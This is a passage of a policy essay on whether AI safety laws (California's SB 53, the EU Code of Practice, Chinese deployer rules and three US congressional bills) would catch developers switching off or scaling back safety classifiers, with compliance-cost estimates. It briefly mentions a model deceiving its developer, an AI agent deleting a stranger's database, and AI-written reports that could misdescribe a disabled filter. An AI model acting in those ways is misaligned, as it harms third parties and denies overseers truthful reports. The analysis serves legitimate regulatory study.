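Partial cutbacks are harder to police. Suppose one company promises to screen every query for weapons requests, and another promises "appropriate monitoring". If both later screen only half their traffic, the first has clearly broken its promise, but the second may not have. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, lists the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make.

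Incident reports under California's SB 53 would rarely reveal that a developer had switched off a classifier. Developers must report events such as a death caused by loss of control over a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk. Switching off a classifier isn't reportable by itself. An employee is more likely to expose it, and the law protects safety staff who report violations to the attorney general. The law also bans materially misleading statements about whether a large developer is following its framework.

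The EU's Code has more provisions that could catch a cutback:

- At least once a year, a signatory must assess whether it has followed its own framework, and record any failures and the reasons for them.
- It must allow a safety margin for the possibility that someone will circumvent or deactivate a safeguard.
- If it has reason to think that its case for releasing a model no longer holds, it must update its report to the AI Office.
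- After a serious incident, it must report any safeguards that failed or that someone got round.

A signatory also has to update the report every six months for its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools haven't changed, so it could skip one even after cutting back on an external filter. The general duty to update would still apply if the cut undermined the safety case, but the company is the first to judge whether it did.

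The AI Act allows far larger penalties than SB 53. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion. A fine that large would outweigh several years of savings from dropping a 1% check, provided the company expects to be caught.

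The chance that a developer is caught cutting back on safety checks depends partly on the regulator's staffing. In a statement included with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. Even a well-staffed office would have trouble using the required reports to spot partial cutbacks, because neither the Code nor SB 53 requires developers to report the share of queries that each check covers. Developers could easily calculate that figure from their logs.

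Outside auditors might fill some of the gap. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. Auditors would notice a classifier that had stopped running if they could see a year of traffic logs, but not if they saw only the company's release documents.

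### Developers and deployers

SB 53 puts its duties on the company that trains a model. It uses "deploy" to mean making a model available to others, so a shop that builds a chatbot on Claude isn't a frontier developer. Anthropic has to follow its own framework for the model the shop uses, but the shop can leave out Amazon's optional filters without breaking SB 53. The law also doesn't cover a company that downloads a powerful open-weight model and runs it without a guard, unless that company has itself used more than $10^{26}$ operations to train a frontier model.

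The EU's Code likewise covers providers of models, not every business that uses them. Under the Code, a provider should consider the software that other businesses are likely to build its model into. One suggested safeguard is to give those businesses tools they can use, and such tools would include a guard model like gpt-oss-safeguard.

In China, the company that offers an AI service to the public (the deployer) is legally responsible for what it generates, even if another company trained the model. This gives the deployer a direct reason to pay for filters. The rule may be better suited to harms such as insults and leaked personal data, which small models can also cause and the deployer can easily monitor. For dangerous knowledge of biology, the developer is better placed to act, because only it can filter the original training data.

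American federal proposals have mostly followed California. A draft that circulated in June 2026 focused on frontier developers and left most deployers outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). Ordinary laws on negligence, privacy and consumer protection can still apply to deployers. But these laws don't usually require a business to run a classifier on every query, so many deployers will decide whether to use one by comparing its price with the chance of a lawsuit.

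### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had three main proposals for frontier AI by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The original version would have required risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties depending on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three proposals, with no binding federal safety standards. It would probably let developers choose their safeguards, as SB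 53 does, but add outside checks.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on independent organisations to verify safety. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used internally or released. The models would have to meet government standards.

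Requiring approval before release could make an expensive runtime measure worthwhile, because the developer couldn't sell the new model without the measure. A company's own risk threshold can have the same effect. A test before release does less to stop the developer from cutting back safeguards later, unless approval depends on keeping them running. Evaluators based inside the company would be well placed to check that they are still running, if the final law gave them access to records of live traffic.

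As with any performance standard, the effect would also depend on whether evaluators tested the whole service or only the model. Tests before internal use might favour fixes made through training, because the runtime checks meant for customer use might not be running yet.

The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This liability would more clearly cover an agent that deletes a stranger's database than a chatbot that helps a criminal, because the criminal intended the harm. It would therefore give developers a stronger reason to monitor agents and train them to behave well than to filter users' requests.

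A separate power would let the Commerce Department's AI centre require "meaningful human oversight" and limits on the growth of models' capabilities. Human oversight is a continuing cost, and it could be large if people had to review much of the research done by AI agents. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months. Anthropic cut the overhead of its classifiers by more than 90% in less time than that, so an estimate of compliance costs made when the law passed could be badly out of date by the time the measures took effect.

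### What compliance costs

Estimates of the cost of AI rules mostly count staff time and outside advice. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected suppliers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to spend €6,000–7,000 on meeting the requirements for an average system worth about €170,000. Verification would add €3,000–7,500. A business using a system that needed human oversight would spend another €5,000–8,000 a year on that oversight.

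These figures come from a Commission-funded study in which researchers listed the tasks a company would have to do and estimated how long each would take. The estimates separate a mostly one-time cost for the supplier from a yearly cost for the user. At the midpoint of each range, the user will have spent more on oversight within two years than the supplier spends on compliance. The study did not estimate a cost per query, and it predates the rules for general-purpose models.

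*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), from the Center for Data Innovation, gave a much higher total of €31 billion over five years. The think tank's parent organisation receives money from technology companies. It estimated that a business with revenue of €10 million could spend up to €400,000 to offer one high-risk system, largely because it would need a quality management system. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's study objected that many companies already have quality management systems and that the think tank had treated an upper limit as typical. Both sides had an interest in the answer, but the objection seems right for established companies and weaker for start-ups.

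An estimate that leaves out computing could miss most of the cost of a frontier AI rule. If writing and updating the documents for SB 53 takes ten employees who cost $400,000 a year each, that comes to $4 million a year, while a classifier with a 1% overhead costs $130 million a year at Anthropic's scale. Analysts usually count only the spending that a law adds, though, and Anthropic already ran classifiers before SB 53 took effect. The law would cost the company much more if it later wanted to drop a classifier but had to keep it under its framework.

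AI may reduce the cost of the paperwork. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, the legal researchers Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier argue that future AI systems will be able to do many compliance tasks cheaply. They suggest that legislators could pass a rule now that takes effect only once AI can largely automate compliance. Lower compliance costs would help small companies most, because they spread the cost of documents and tests over fewer queries.

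Automation would do less to reduce the cost of a classifier, since software already does nearly all of that work. That cost depends on the price of computing and the design of the check. A rule that took effect only once compliance became cheap would leave people unprotected until then, so such a rule suits reporting duties better than safeguards against existing dangers. Regulators would still need a way to test reports written by AI, because a company could use the same tools to write a convincing account of a filter it had switched off.
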